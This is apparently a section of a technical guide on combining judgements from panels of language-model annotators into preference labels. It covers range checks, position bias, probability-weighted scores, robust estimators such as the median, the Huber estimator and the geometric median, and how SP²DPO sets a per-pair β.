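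A missing score can also stop annotators' offsets from cancelling. Suppose a strict annotator gives Responses 1 and 2 scores of 5 and 4, and a generous one gives them 8 and 7. Both prefer Response 1. If the generous annotator's call for Response 1 fails, the averages become 5 and 5.5, and Response 2 wins. Unless the developer has already corrected the offsets, it is safer to discard both of an annotator's scores for a pair when one is missing.

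Some annotators give a score when they should decline. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark of annotators that judge images and text, added an "N/A" option for items that were impossible to assess. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL then declined nearly half the items in one category of altered inputs. The scores that models still gave were as unreliable as before, so the option catches only some of the bad judgements.

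### Range checks

The next check rejects scores that the scale does not allow. Suppose two annotators give a response 7 and 6 out of 10 and a third gives it 85, perhaps as a percentage. The mean is 32.7. Lowering the 85 to 10 brings the mean to 7.7 but turns a formatting error into a perfect score. Recording the 85 as missing gives a mean of 6.5.

Acharya and colleagues recorded scores as low as −1 on the HelpSteer 2 scale, which starts at 0. In one of their simulations, the corrupted scores lie far outside the scale, so a range check would remove most of them before a robust rule had to handle them.

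A range check can't catch an error that is also a valid score. A failed call recorded as 0 is out of range on UltraFeedback's scale of 1 to 5, but on HelpSteer 2 it looks like a very bad response, so the parser has to mark failed calls as missing when they happen. A range check also misses a score of 1 from an annotator that mixed up the two responses, and errors like that call for a robust aggregation rule.

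### Judging each pair in both orders

Suppose Response 2 is slightly better, and an annotator with no position bias would give it a probability of 0.60. This annotator adds 0.20 to whichever response comes first:

| Order | Probability for Response 1 | Probability for Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 first | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Response 2 first | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The label would be wrong with only the first order. The mean and median across annotators would also be wrong if every annotator had the same bias and saw the same order. Averaging the two orders recovers 0.60.

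The recovery is exact here because the bias is a fixed amount of probability, which is impossible near 0 or 1. A more realistic model adds the bias $b$ to the log-odds $d$, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement. The average over both orders is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\big]$$

This is above one half exactly when $d$ is positive, so the right response is still preferred, but a strong bias pulls the average towards one half. With an unbiased probability of 0.60 and $b = 2$, the two orders give 0.92 and 0.17, and their average is only 0.54. Averaging the log-odds instead and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.60.

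Position bias varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 annotators in March and April 2026 and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 50%. On MT-Bench, the gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. For the 16 annotators also tested for consistency, swapping the order of the two responses changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers.

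Repeating a call in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, yet its test–retest reliability was 0.992. Shaik and colleagues tested four small open-weight models and found that repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47, depending on the model.

The bias also depends on the task, so a published figure can't replace a pilot. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 4.1 points in the MT-Bench test. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of news summaries in which Haiku's preference was inconsistent between the two orders, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 inconsistent comparisons and a much weaker preference for the second position. Each annotator therefore has to see both orders. Showing one order to half the panel and the other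 order to the rest would not cancel the bias, because the two halves may be biased by different amounts.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Randomising the order instead needs no extra calls and prevents an overall tilt towards one position, but it does not correct individual labels. The second call also shows which verdicts are unreliable. On JudgeBench, swapping the order reversed 32% to 50% of verdicts from the four models Shaik and colleagues tested. On the pairs where the verdict reversed, the first verdict was right only 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% on the others.

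Shaik and colleagues also tried to predict reversals from a model's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair whose verdict would reverse and one whose verdict would not, their classifier told the two apart correctly 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 62% for Llama 3.1 8B. Such a classifier might eventually make some second calls unnecessary, but they did not test how many, and it requires access to the model's internals.

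The developer should average the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner. In the table's example, the judge picks whichever response comes first, so combining the two verdicts gives a tie, while averaging the probabilities gives the right answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the difference on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the better response is known. They had Llama 3.1 8B reason briefly and then choose a winner or a tie. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took the most likely answer in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first. For GPT-4o, which was less affected by order, the figures were 88.1% and 88.4%.

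### Reading the probabilities behind a score

The same principle applies to scores. Before a model writes "7", it assigns a probability to every possible token. A pipeline that reads only the text keeps the most likely score, the mode, and discards the rest. Lee and colleagues instead used the probability-weighted mean. If an annotator gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, both have a mode of 7, but their means are 7.4 and 6.2.

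Wang and colleagues tested whether the mean is more accurate than the mode. They used four annotators and three ways of asking: scoring each response alone, scoring both in one prompt, and choosing the better response. They ran each combination with and without a brief explanation before the verdict, on four categories of RewardBench and on 1,132 MT-Bench pairs with unanimous human verdicts. The mean was more accurate in 92 of the 120 cases. These cases share models and data, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests.

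When annotators scored one response at a time, the mean score was more accurate than the mode on RewardBench for all four models, with and without reasoning. The table gives accuracy with scores from 1 to 9, counting a tie as half right.

| Annotator | No reasoning: mode | No reasoning: mean | Reasoning first: mode | Reasoning first: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
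| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

When annotators scored both responses in one prompt, using the mean instead of the mode gained at most 2.1 points on RewardBench. When they chose the better response, the largest gain was 10.1 points, but that comparison also changed when the two response orders were combined. Wang and colleagues combined them after picking verdicts when they used the mode, but before picking verdicts when they used the mean.

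For single scores, the mean helps mostly by breaking ties. Without reasoning, the two responses had the same modal score in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's. The mean picked the better response in 72% and 69% of those pairs, respectively, while a tie counts as half correct. Breaking ties therefore adds about 4 and 7 percentage points of accuracy, nearly the whole gain for each model.

Wang and colleagues also tested six other ways to compare two score distributions, again without reasoning:

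| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile of each distribution | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole score | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Chance that a random score for one response beats one for the other | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Share of quantiles at which one response is ahead | 87.9% | 79.0% |
| Mean, reduced when low scores are likely | 88.4% | 79.9% |

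The last method slightly beat the plain mean here, but on MT-Bench the two were within 0.2 points of each other, so the plain mean is good enough. A scale from 1 to 99 reduced ties and helped the median but did not improve the mean. It also spread GPT-4o's probability over so many tokens that the 20 its interface reports covered only about 90% of the total.

This doesn't show that the mean is also the best way to combine different annotators. A small probability on a low score within one call reflects the annotator's doubts, but a single low score in a panel may be a gross error. When Wang and colleagues found no valid score, they recorded the lowest score or a tie, but a panel should record a missing value instead.

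The result may not hold for models that reason before answering. Even a brief explanation reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale, and the advantage of the mean fell from 4.0 points to 2.3. Once the model has reached a verdict in its explanation, it puts most of its probability on one score. This effect could be stronger in models trained to reason at length, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The remaining uncertainty would then be in how the verdict varies between chains of reasoning, which can't be measured from the final token of a single chain. Sampling several chains might capture it, although Lee and colleagues lost accuracy when they tried this with an older model.

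Another obstacle is that most of the nine providers in the study by Norman and colleagues do not release token probabilities. A developer can instead estimate the mean by sampling scores repeatedly at temperature 1, but this is expensive. GPT-4o's scores without reasoning have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the scale from 1 to 9, so the average of nine samples would still have a standard error of about 0.27 points.

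## Mean, median, trimmed mean and M-estimators: definitions and properties

Cleaning does not catch gross errors that look like valid judgements, so the aggregation rule should limit their effect without wasting the information in the other judgements. The mean is the most precise when the judgements are good, but it has no protection against bad ones. The median is somewhat less precise but offers the strongest protection. The trimmed mean and M-estimators are compromises between the two.

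Suppose five annotators estimate the probability that Response 1 is better than Response 2, and answer 0.05, 0.06, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.90. The fifth annotator mixed up the two responses and would otherwise have answered 0.10, which would have made the average 0.086.

### The contamination model

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of contamination in 1964. It mixes normal noise with gross errors:

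$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,N(q,\sigma^2) + \varepsilon H$$

Here $q$ is the right answer, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ordinary noise and $\varepsilon$ is the contamination rate. The bad values can follow any distribution $H$.

Acharya and colleagues adapted the model to panels of annotators. Each annotator has its own contamination rate $\alpha_i$, and a judgement can be a vector of attribute scores. $H$ covers several known failures, such as a zero from a broken parser, full marks for every response, or the correct scores reversed. The average contamination rate has to stay below one half, because otherwise the bad judgements could look like those of a consistent panel with a different opinion, and no rule could identify which group was right.

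The model also assumes that the ordinary judgements centre on the right answer, so none of the rules below can remove a bias that all the annotators share.

### The rules on one example

The mean of the five values is 0.246. It minimises the sum of squared deviations, so a distant value has a large effect on it.

The median is the middle value, here 0.10, or the average of the two middle values when the number of annotators is even. It minimises the sum of absolute deviations. With an odd number of annotators, the median probability is above one half exactly when most of them favour Response 1, so picking the winner by the median is the same as taking a majority vote.

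Every rule picks Response 2 in this example, and only the soft label differs. With closer judgements, the winner can differ too. If the values were 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, the mean would be 0.534, which favours Response 1, although four of the five annotators prefer Response 2.

The trimmed mean drops the $m$ lowest and $m$ highest values and averages the rest. With the values in increasing order, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(n)}$, it is

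$$\frac{1}{n-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n-m} x_{(i)}$$

Dropping one value at each end leaves 0.06, 0.10 and 0.12, so the trimmed mean is 0.093. The Winsorised mean is similar but replaces each dropped value with the nearest remaining one. Here it is the average of 0.06, 0.06, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12, or 0.092.

Software usually asks for a percentage to trim, which may remove nothing from a small panel. Rousseeuw (2019), in the course slides *Robust Statistics*, rounds $(n-1)\alpha$ down to get the number of values to drop at each end. With $\alpha = 0.25$, a panel of five loses one value at each end. A panel of three or four loses none, so its trimmed mean is the ordinary mean. Developers can avoid this by setting the number of values directly. Acharya and colleagues use "trimmed mean" for a different rule, which drops the values farthest from the mean, whichever side they are on.

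An M-estimator is the number $\mu$ that minimises a chosen loss $\rho$ over the deviations, which are first divided by a measure of spread $s$:

$$\hat\mu = \arg\min_\mu \sum_{i=1}^n \rho\!\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{s}\right)$$

The loss $u^2/2$ gives the mean and $|u|$ gives the median. Huber's loss is quadratic for small deviations and linear for large ones:

$$\rho_c(u) = \begin{cases} u^2/2 & |u| \le c \\ c|u| - c^2/2 & |u| > c \end{cases}$$

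The slope of the loss measures how strongly a value pulls the estimate towards it. Under Huber's loss, this pull grows with the value's distance from the estimate up to $c$ and then stays constant.

### The Huber estimate step by step

The spread $s$ has to resist bad values too, or one of them could widen the cutoff and let itself in. The usual choice is the MAD, the median absolute deviation from the median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the noise is normal. For the five values:

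1. The median is 0.10, and the distances from it are 0.05, 0.04, 0, 0.02 and 0.80.
2. The median distance is 0.04, so $s = 1.4826 \times 0.04 = 0.0593$.
3. With the common choice $c = 1.345$, the cutoff is $1.345 \times 0.0593 = 0.0798$.
4. Values within the cutoff get weight 1. A value farther away gets the cutoff divided by its distance, which for 0.90 is $0.0798/0.80 = 0.0997$.
5. The weighted mean is the new estimate. Steps 4 and 5 repeat, with $s$ fixed, until the estimate stops changing.

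| Round | Estimate before | Weight of the four low values | Weight of 0.90 | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10000 | 1 | 0.0997 | 0.10238 |
| 2 | 0.10238 | 1 | 0.1000 | 0.10244 |
| 3 | 0.10244 | 1 | 0.1000 | 0.10244 |

The estimate is 0.102, which equals the mean of the data after replacing 0.90 with 0.182, the estimate plus the cutoff. Rousseeuw notes that the procedure always converges to a single solution for losses like Huber's, where a data point's influence never decreases as it gets farther from the estimate.

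Other losses give very distant values no influence. Tukey's bisquare gives a value at scaled distance $u$ the weight $(1-u^2/c^2)^2$ up to $c$ and zero beyond it. With $c = 4.68$, it gives 0.90 no weight and returns 0.082. However, it can have several solutions, so if a panel splits into two groups, the result may depend on where the iteration starts. It may also discard a minority that detected a real defect, whereas Huber's loss always gives that minority some influence.

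### What one bad value can do

To compare the rules, keep the four good values and vary the fifth:

| Fifth value | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.066 |
| 0.15 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.096 |
| 0.30 | 0.126 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.102 |
| 0.90 | 0.246 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.102 |

The mean keeps changing with the fifth value, however extreme that value becomes. The Huber estimate equals the mean while the fifth value is plausible and then stops changing. The trimmed mean and median also stop changing. However, when the fifth value is between 0.06 and 0.10, it is itself the median, so any error in it shifts the median by the full amount but the mean by only one fifth as much.

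The influence function measures how far an estimate moves, per unit of contamination, when a tiny share of the values in a very large sample sits at a point $x$. For the mean it is $x - q$, which has no limit. For normal noise, its size never exceeds about $1.25\sigma$ for the median or $1.64\sigma$ for the Huber estimate with $c = 1.345$. When $n$ is large, a single bad value among $n$ therefore moves the median by at most roughly $1.25\sigma/n$ and this Huber estimate by at most roughly $1.64\sigma/n$.

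Some developers prefer to delete outliers and average the rest, often treating any value more than three standard deviations from the mean as an outlier. This rule can never remove a value from a panel of ten or fewer, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation it is measured against. No value among $n$ can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.15 for three values, 1.79 for five and 2.85 for ten. In the example, 0.90 is 1.78 standard deviations from the mean but 13.5 times $s$ from the median. Rousseeuw shows the same effect with the logarithms of ten incomes, where one obviously extreme value scores 2.8 on the usual measure and 31 on a robust one.

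### What several bad values can do

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad values that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is $1/n$, because one bad value is enough. For a trimmed mean that drops $m$ values at each end it is $(m+1)/n$. For the median it is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, so bad values must make up at least half the panel. No estimator that shifts and rescales with the data has a higher breakdown point. M-estimators that limit each value's influence match the median's breakdown point if their estimate of spread does not break down first.

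A second bad value shows the difference. If the panel returns 0.05, 0.06, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, the estimates are:

- mean: 0.412
- trimmed mean, dropping one at each end: 0.353
- Huber: 0.136
- median: 0.10

The trimmed mean drops 0.95 and one good value, which leaves 0.90 in the average. It tolerates one bad value at each end but not two at the same end.

Below the breakdown point, bad values still have some effect. In a very large panel with normal noise, a share $\varepsilon$ of bad values can shift the median by at most

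$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2-2\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. That is $0.14\sigma$ at 10% contamination and $0.57\sigma$ at 30%. According to Rousseeuw, no other rule of this kind has a smaller worst-case shift at any contamination rate. More annotators with the same failure rate do not reduce it.

### The price in precision

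A rule's efficiency is the best possible variance divided by the rule's variance, for normal noise. It shows how much precision this protection loses when it isn't needed. The mean has an efficiency of 100%. In large samples the median's efficiency is $2/\pi$, or 63.7%, which *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) describes as squandering over a third of the data. Taking a median of medians lowers efficiency further, to a limit of about 41% for two levels.

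The Huber estimate loses much less efficiency. Rousseeuw gives an efficiency of 95% for $c = 1.345$ and 96.5% for $c = 1.5$. The estimate approaches the median as $c$ shrinks to zero and the mean as $c$ grows without limit.

Huber also proved that, for large samples with symmetric contamination, this loss gives an estimate with the smallest worst-case variance of any rule that shifts along with the data. The right cutoff falls as the contamination rate rises, from 1.345 at about 6% to 1.14 at 10%. Huber's rule is therefore best when bad values scatter on both sides, but the median is best when they all err in the same direction.

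A small amount of contamination can eliminate the mean's advantage in precision over the median. Suppose one judgement in ten has three times the usual standard deviation but no bias. The variance of a single judgement rises from $\sigma^2$ to $0.9\sigma^2 + 0.1 \times 9\sigma^2 = 1.8\sigma^2$, so the variance of the mean rises by 80%. The variance of the median rises by only about 15%, which makes the mean and median equally precise in large panels.

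### Panels of three to five

Most of this theory is about large samples, but a panel of annotators is tiny. The median is more efficient in small samples than its large-sample limit suggests. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) lists its efficiency as 74% for three values, 70% for five and 78% for six. Calculating it for four values gives 84%. The variances below are for normal noise with a variance of 1.

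| Annotators | Variance of mean | Variance of median | Efficiency of median | Bad values the median tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.449 | 74% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 84% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.287 | 70% | 2 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.215 | 78% | 2 |

The median is more efficient with an even number of annotators because it then averages the two middle values. Adding a fourth annotator makes the median much more precise but does not let it tolerate more bad values. Adding a fifth lets it tolerate one more bad value but barely improves its precision. On clean data, the median of five annotators is about as precise as the mean of 3.5 annotators.

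A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end equals the median on panels of three or four, because only the middle one or two values remain. The two estimators first differ on panels of five, where the trimmed mean has an efficiency of 88%, compared with 70% for the median, but tolerates only one bad value on a side instead of two.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimator, another classical rule, averages every pair of values and takes the median of those averages. It looks better than either on efficiency, with 92% for three values and 94% for five. But with three values, the median of the pair averages is the average of the highest and lowest, so the rule ignores the middle value and keeps any outlier. With four, it equals the mean, as Rousseeuw and Verboven (2002) point out in *Robust estimation in very small samples*. With five, it tolerates one bad value, and it returns 0.10 in the example.

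M-estimators have a different weakness on small panels because they rely on a measure of spread, which is hard to estimate from few values. Rousseeuw and Verboven studied samples of three to eight values and concluded that a robust estimate of the centre needs at least three values, but a robust estimate of the spread needs at least four. With three values, the MAD is the gap between the middle value and its nearer neighbour. If two annotators give almost the same probability, the MAD is almost zero and an ordinary third judgement looks like a gross error. Even with five values, the MAD is only about half as efficient as the standard deviation when the noise is normal. The Huber estimate's 95% efficiency assumes that the spread is well known, so an estimate that uses the MAD of only five judgements is unlikely to reach it.

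Coarse scales make this worse. Suppose five annotators score a response 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1. The distances from the median are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the MAD is zero, and so is the cutoff in step 4 of the Huber procedure. This happens whenever more than half the panel gives the same score, which is common on a five-point scale. Code that doesn't check for it will divide by zero or return the median without warning.

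Two recent software packages handle the problem slightly differently. The R package by Adler (2026), also titled *Robust Estimation in Very Small Samples*, uses an M-estimator with a smooth loss that Rousseeuw and Verboven chose for small samples. Its pull is $\tanh(u/2)$, which levels off gradually, whereas Huber's has a corner. With the same $s$ of 0.0593, the estimate in the example is 0.114. For three or fewer values, the package returns the median. The faster version by Dittrich (2026), *Fast Robust Estimation in Very Small Samples*, runs the full procedure on three values if the user supplies a known spread. If the MAD collapses when the package estimates the spread of a very small sample, the package instead uses the mean absolute deviation from the median, which is positive unless all the values are equal.

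For preference labels, supplying the spread is the better solution, because the developer has thousands of items to estimate it from. After correcting offsets in the pilot, the developer can pool all calls' deviations from their item averages and compute a single $s$. The pooled median absolute deviation (MAD) can still be zero on a coarse scale if most deviations are zero. The mean absolute deviation, multiplied by 1.2533 to match the standard deviation, avoids this, and a few gross errors among thousands of bounded scores barely affect it. With $s = 1$, the scores 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1 have a Huber estimate of 3.91, compared with a mean of 3.6 and a median of 4. A fixed spread also makes the Huber estimate differ from the median on a panel of three. For the scores 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90 with $s = 0.05$, the Huber estimate is 0.109 and the median is 0.10.

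Some implementations estimate the centre and spread together, which is called Huber's Proposal 2. Rousseeuw and Verboven found that this method lacks robustness even in samples this small. Dittrich attributes this to positive feedback between the two estimates. An outlier widens the estimated spread, which gives the outlier more weight and moves the estimated centre towards it. Holding the spread fixed prevents this feedback.

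### Breakdown happens item by item

A median of three tolerates one bad value, which sounds like protection against a contamination rate of up to a third. But failures don't spread themselves evenly, one to an item. If each call fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that two or more of three fail is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

This is 2.8% when $p$ is 10% and 21.6% when it is 30%. He and colleagues labelled 59,960 pairs, and 2.8% of a dataset that size is about 1,700 labels. The table gives the share of items with enough failures to break each rule.

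| Rule | Failures needed | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of three | 1 | 27.1% | 65.7% |
| Median of three | 2 | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| Median of four | 2 | 5.2% | 34.8% |
| Trimmed mean of five, one dropped at each end | 2 | 8.1% | 47.2% |
| Median of five | 3 | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| Median of nine | 5 | 0.1% | 9.9% |

These are upper limits on the damage, because two failures in opposite directions may cancel. The trimmed mean of five has more exposed items than the median of three, despite using two more calls, but it is more precise on items where nothing fails.

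For the same average failure rate, a median of three annotators breaks less often when most failures come from one annotator, because the median can tolerate one unreliable member. Suppose one annotator fails 33% of the time and the other two 1% of the time. The median then breaks on 0.7% of items. If all three failed at the average rate of 11.7%, it would break on 3.8%. The calculation assumes that annotators fail independently, which is optimistic if the same difficult requests confuse all of them.

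### Is the bias of the mean really unbounded?

Acharya and colleagues call their method RoPoLL, for Robust Panel of LLM Judges. Their main argument for it is a theorem about the mean. If annotator $i$ fails at rate $\alpha_i$ and its failed judgements average $\mu_i$, the expected error of the mean of $N$ annotators is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,(\mu_i - q)$$

By the theorem, this bias is unbounded for any positive contamination rate, however large the panel. In the proof, one annotator that sometimes fails has its bad score at a distance of $NB/\alpha_i$ from the truth. The formula then gives a bias of exactly $B$, which can be any number.

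The proof relies on scores that can be arbitrarily far from the right one, but real scales are bounded. On a scale from 0 to $K$, a bad score is at most $K$ from the right one, so one bad annotator of $N$ moves the mean by at most $K/N$. That is 1.33 points for three annotators on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.2 for five annotators giving probabilities. In the running example, the fifth annotator's mistake moved the mean by 0.16. The mean's expected bias is at most $K$ times the average failure rate. The theorem therefore doesn't apply once a range check has removed impossible scores, and the gap between the mean and robust rules is no longer infinite.

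Adding annotators with the same failure rate does not reduce the mean's average bias, because the number of failures grows in proportion. Suppose a response deserves 3 out of 4 and each annotator returns 0 on 5% of calls. The mean is too low by 0.15 on average, however many annotators there are. If the ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.7, the median of a very large panel is too low by about 0.05, a worthwhile threefold reduction in bias.

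Even that bias may be harmless for preference labels, because failures that return 0 at the same rate for both responses shrink the average margin by 5% without changing its sign. But an individual item can lose its preference when a call fails for one response and not the other. If the better response gets scores of 3, 3 and 0 and the worse one gets 2, 2 and 2, both means are 2 and the preference is lost, while the medians of 3 and 2 preserve it.

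### Scores on several attributes

When annotators return a vector of scores, a developer can take the median of each attribute separately. This is the coordinate-wise median. The alternative that Acharya and colleagues recommend is the geometric median, the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to the score vectors $y_i$:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^N \lVert z - y_i \rVert$$

It has no simple formula when there are two or more attributes. The Weiszfeld iteration finds it by repeated weighted averaging, much like the Huber procedure:

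$$z^{(t+1)} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\max\big(\lVert z^{(t)} - y_i\rVert,\ \eta\big)}$$

The iteration starts at the mean. Vectors far from the current estimate get small weights, and the small constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero when the estimate equals one of the vectors. The computation takes microseconds, while each call to an annotator model takes seconds.

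The coordinate-wise and geometric medians both tolerate one bad vector in three and two in five. The coordinate-wise median doesn't need to detect an unusual combination of scores to resist it. Acharya and colleagues argue for the geometric median because the coordinate-wise median can't detect such combinations. In their example, the right scores are (2.5, 2.5), three annotators are close to them, and a fourth returns (0, 5). Each bad score is allowed on its own scale, but the combination is far from the others. If the three good vectors are (2.4, 2.6), (2.5, 2.4) and (2.6, 2.5), the coordinate-wise median of all four is (2.45, 2.55) and the geometric median is (2.4, 2.6), which is slightly farther from the right scores.

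A better argument is a geometric result that they take from earlier work. If a share of at least $1-\alpha$ of the vectors lies within a distance $r$ of the truth, the geometric median lies within

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\;r$$

wherever the other vectors are. For one bad vector in three this is $1.15r$. The coordinate-wise median can be as far away as $1.41r$, because it may take one attribute from one good annotator and another attribute from the other. The guarantee is stronger for the geometric median, but not by much.

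Acharya and colleagues combine this result with a bound on ordinary noise to get a guarantee about the error on a random item. It holds with probability at least $1 - e^{-N\beta^2/2}$, where $\beta$ must be less than one half. With three annotators that probability is below 32%, so the theorem promises little for the panels they recommend. They also prove a limit on every possible rule. For a constant $c$, $d$ attributes and an average contamination rate $\alpha$, the worst-case expected error is at least

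$$c\,\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

Only the first term shrinks as the panel grows. Robust rules bound the effect of contamination, but no rule can remove it by averaging.

The choice between the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median depends on whether annotator errors affect single attributes or whole score vectors. Suppose a response deserves (4, 4) for truthfulness and helpfulness. One annotator returns (0, 4), another (4, 0) and the third (4, 4). Each attribute has only one bad score, so the coordinate-wise median is (4, 4). But two of the three vectors are bad, which is more than the geometric median can tolerate, and it falls to about (3.15, 3.15). In the simulations by Acharya and colleagues, failures corrupt whole vectors, which suits the geometric median.

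The coordinate-wise median can also misrepresent every annotator. If three annotators return (5, 1, 1), (1, 5, 1) and (1, 1, 5), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1, 1), with a total of 3, although every annotator's total is 7. The geometric median is (2.33, 2.33, 2.33), which preserves the total. However, the geometric median depends on the attributes' units, unlike the coordinate-wise median. If one attribute has a scale from 0 to 100 and the others from 1 to 5, that attribute will dominate the distances, so the developer has to rescale the attributes first.

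*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) uses the coordinate-wise median to screen medical answers written by an AI model. Five annotator models rate each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, with a separate call for each kind, so an answer takes 35 calls. The system flags an answer as critical if the median for any kind of harm reaches 0.4. It flagged 13.4% of answers to questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A flag needs ratings of at least 0.4 from three of the five annotators on the same kind of harm, so one or two annotators that rate too high can't trigger it alone. This limits the effect of annotators such as Gemma 3 27B, which rated social harm at about twice the panel average.

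The same rule can miss harm that annotators classify differently. Suppose two of five annotators rate an answer's informational harm at 0.6, two others rate its psychological harm at 0.6, and all other ratings are 0. Four of the five consider the answer critical, but every median is 0. The geometric median would miss it too, at about 0.22 for each of the two harms. The median of the annotators' highest ratings is 0.6, which flags the answer. Combining each annotator's ratings first also works for preference labels when only an overall score matters. In the example with three totals of 7, adding up each annotator's attribute scores and then taking the median gives 7, without a multidimensional median.

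## Combining a grid of prompts and annotators

The rules in the previous section each turn one list of judgements into one number. When several annotators each answer several wordings of a prompt, the developer has a table of judgements instead. The developer can pool them all or combine them in stages. Combining in stages requires choosing whether to start with the wordings or the annotators, which rule to use at each stage, and when to convert the answers into the quantity that training needs. Depending on these choices, the same nine answers from three annotators and three wordings can give quite different results.

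### How SP²DPO sets β

DPO normally applies one β to every pair. SP²DPO, by He and colleagues, gives each pair its own β so that a clear and reliable difference between two responses counts for more than a doubtful one. It uses existing preference labels, in which the winner is the response with the highest overall score in UltraFeedback and the loser is picked at random from the other three.

The annotators see which response won. Each call returns a gap size, $m_{ijk}$, and a confidence, $c_{ijk}$, both from 0 to 1. The pipeline then takes four steps:

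1. Multiply the two numbers from each call to get an effective gap, $g_{ijk} = m_{ijk}\,c_{ijk}$.
2. Take the median of each annotator's effective gaps over the wordings.
3. Map each annotator's median to a β between 0.03 and 0.3.
4. Average these values over the annotators.

In one line, with $J$ annotators:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[0.03 + 0.27\,\operatorname{median}_k\big(m_{ijk}\,c_{ijk}\big)\Big]$$

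Because β never falls below 0.03, the panel can weaken a label but can't reverse it. If all nine calls reported zero confidence, the model would still train towards the original winner.

Each call also returns the main kind of difference between the responses, such as safety, factuality or style. These categories have no mean or median, so He and colleagues use a majority vote and settle ties by a fixed order that puts safety first. They keep this result for auditing and do not train on it.

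The method needs a complete grid, with a valid answer from every annotator in every wording, so He and colleagues kept 59,960 of the 61,023 usable pairs and dropped the other 1,063. The providers' content filters caused some of the failures, so the dropped pairs probably include a disproportionate share of sensitive requests. Taking the median of whichever wordings succeeded would have kept many of them.

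To justify the median, He and colleagues give the example of an annotator whose three effective gaps for one pair are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90. The mean is 0.337 and the median is 0.06, so one bad prompt makes the mean more than five times the median. The effect on β is smaller, because β is 0.03 even when the gap is zero. The mean gives a β of 0.121 and the median gives 0.046.

### Four rules on one grid

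Suppose that annotator A gives those three answers and two more annotators judge the same pair:

| Annotator | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Median | β from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.046 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.179 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.071 |

The next table compares four ways to combine the nine answers. The last column replaces A's 0.90 with 0.07, which is in line with its other two answers.

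| Rule | Combined gap | β | β without the bad call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all nine | 0.346 | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Median over wordings, then mean over annotators (SP²DPO) | 0.253 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Median of all nine | 0.200 | 0.084 | 0.071 |
| Median over wordings, then median over annotators | 0.150 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

The bad call accounts for the whole difference between the first two rules. It adds 0.025 to β under the pooled mean and nothing under the SP²DPO rule, because A's median is 0.06 with or without it. It also raises the pooled median from 0.15 to 0.20, because it moves one of the nine values from the lower half to the upper half.

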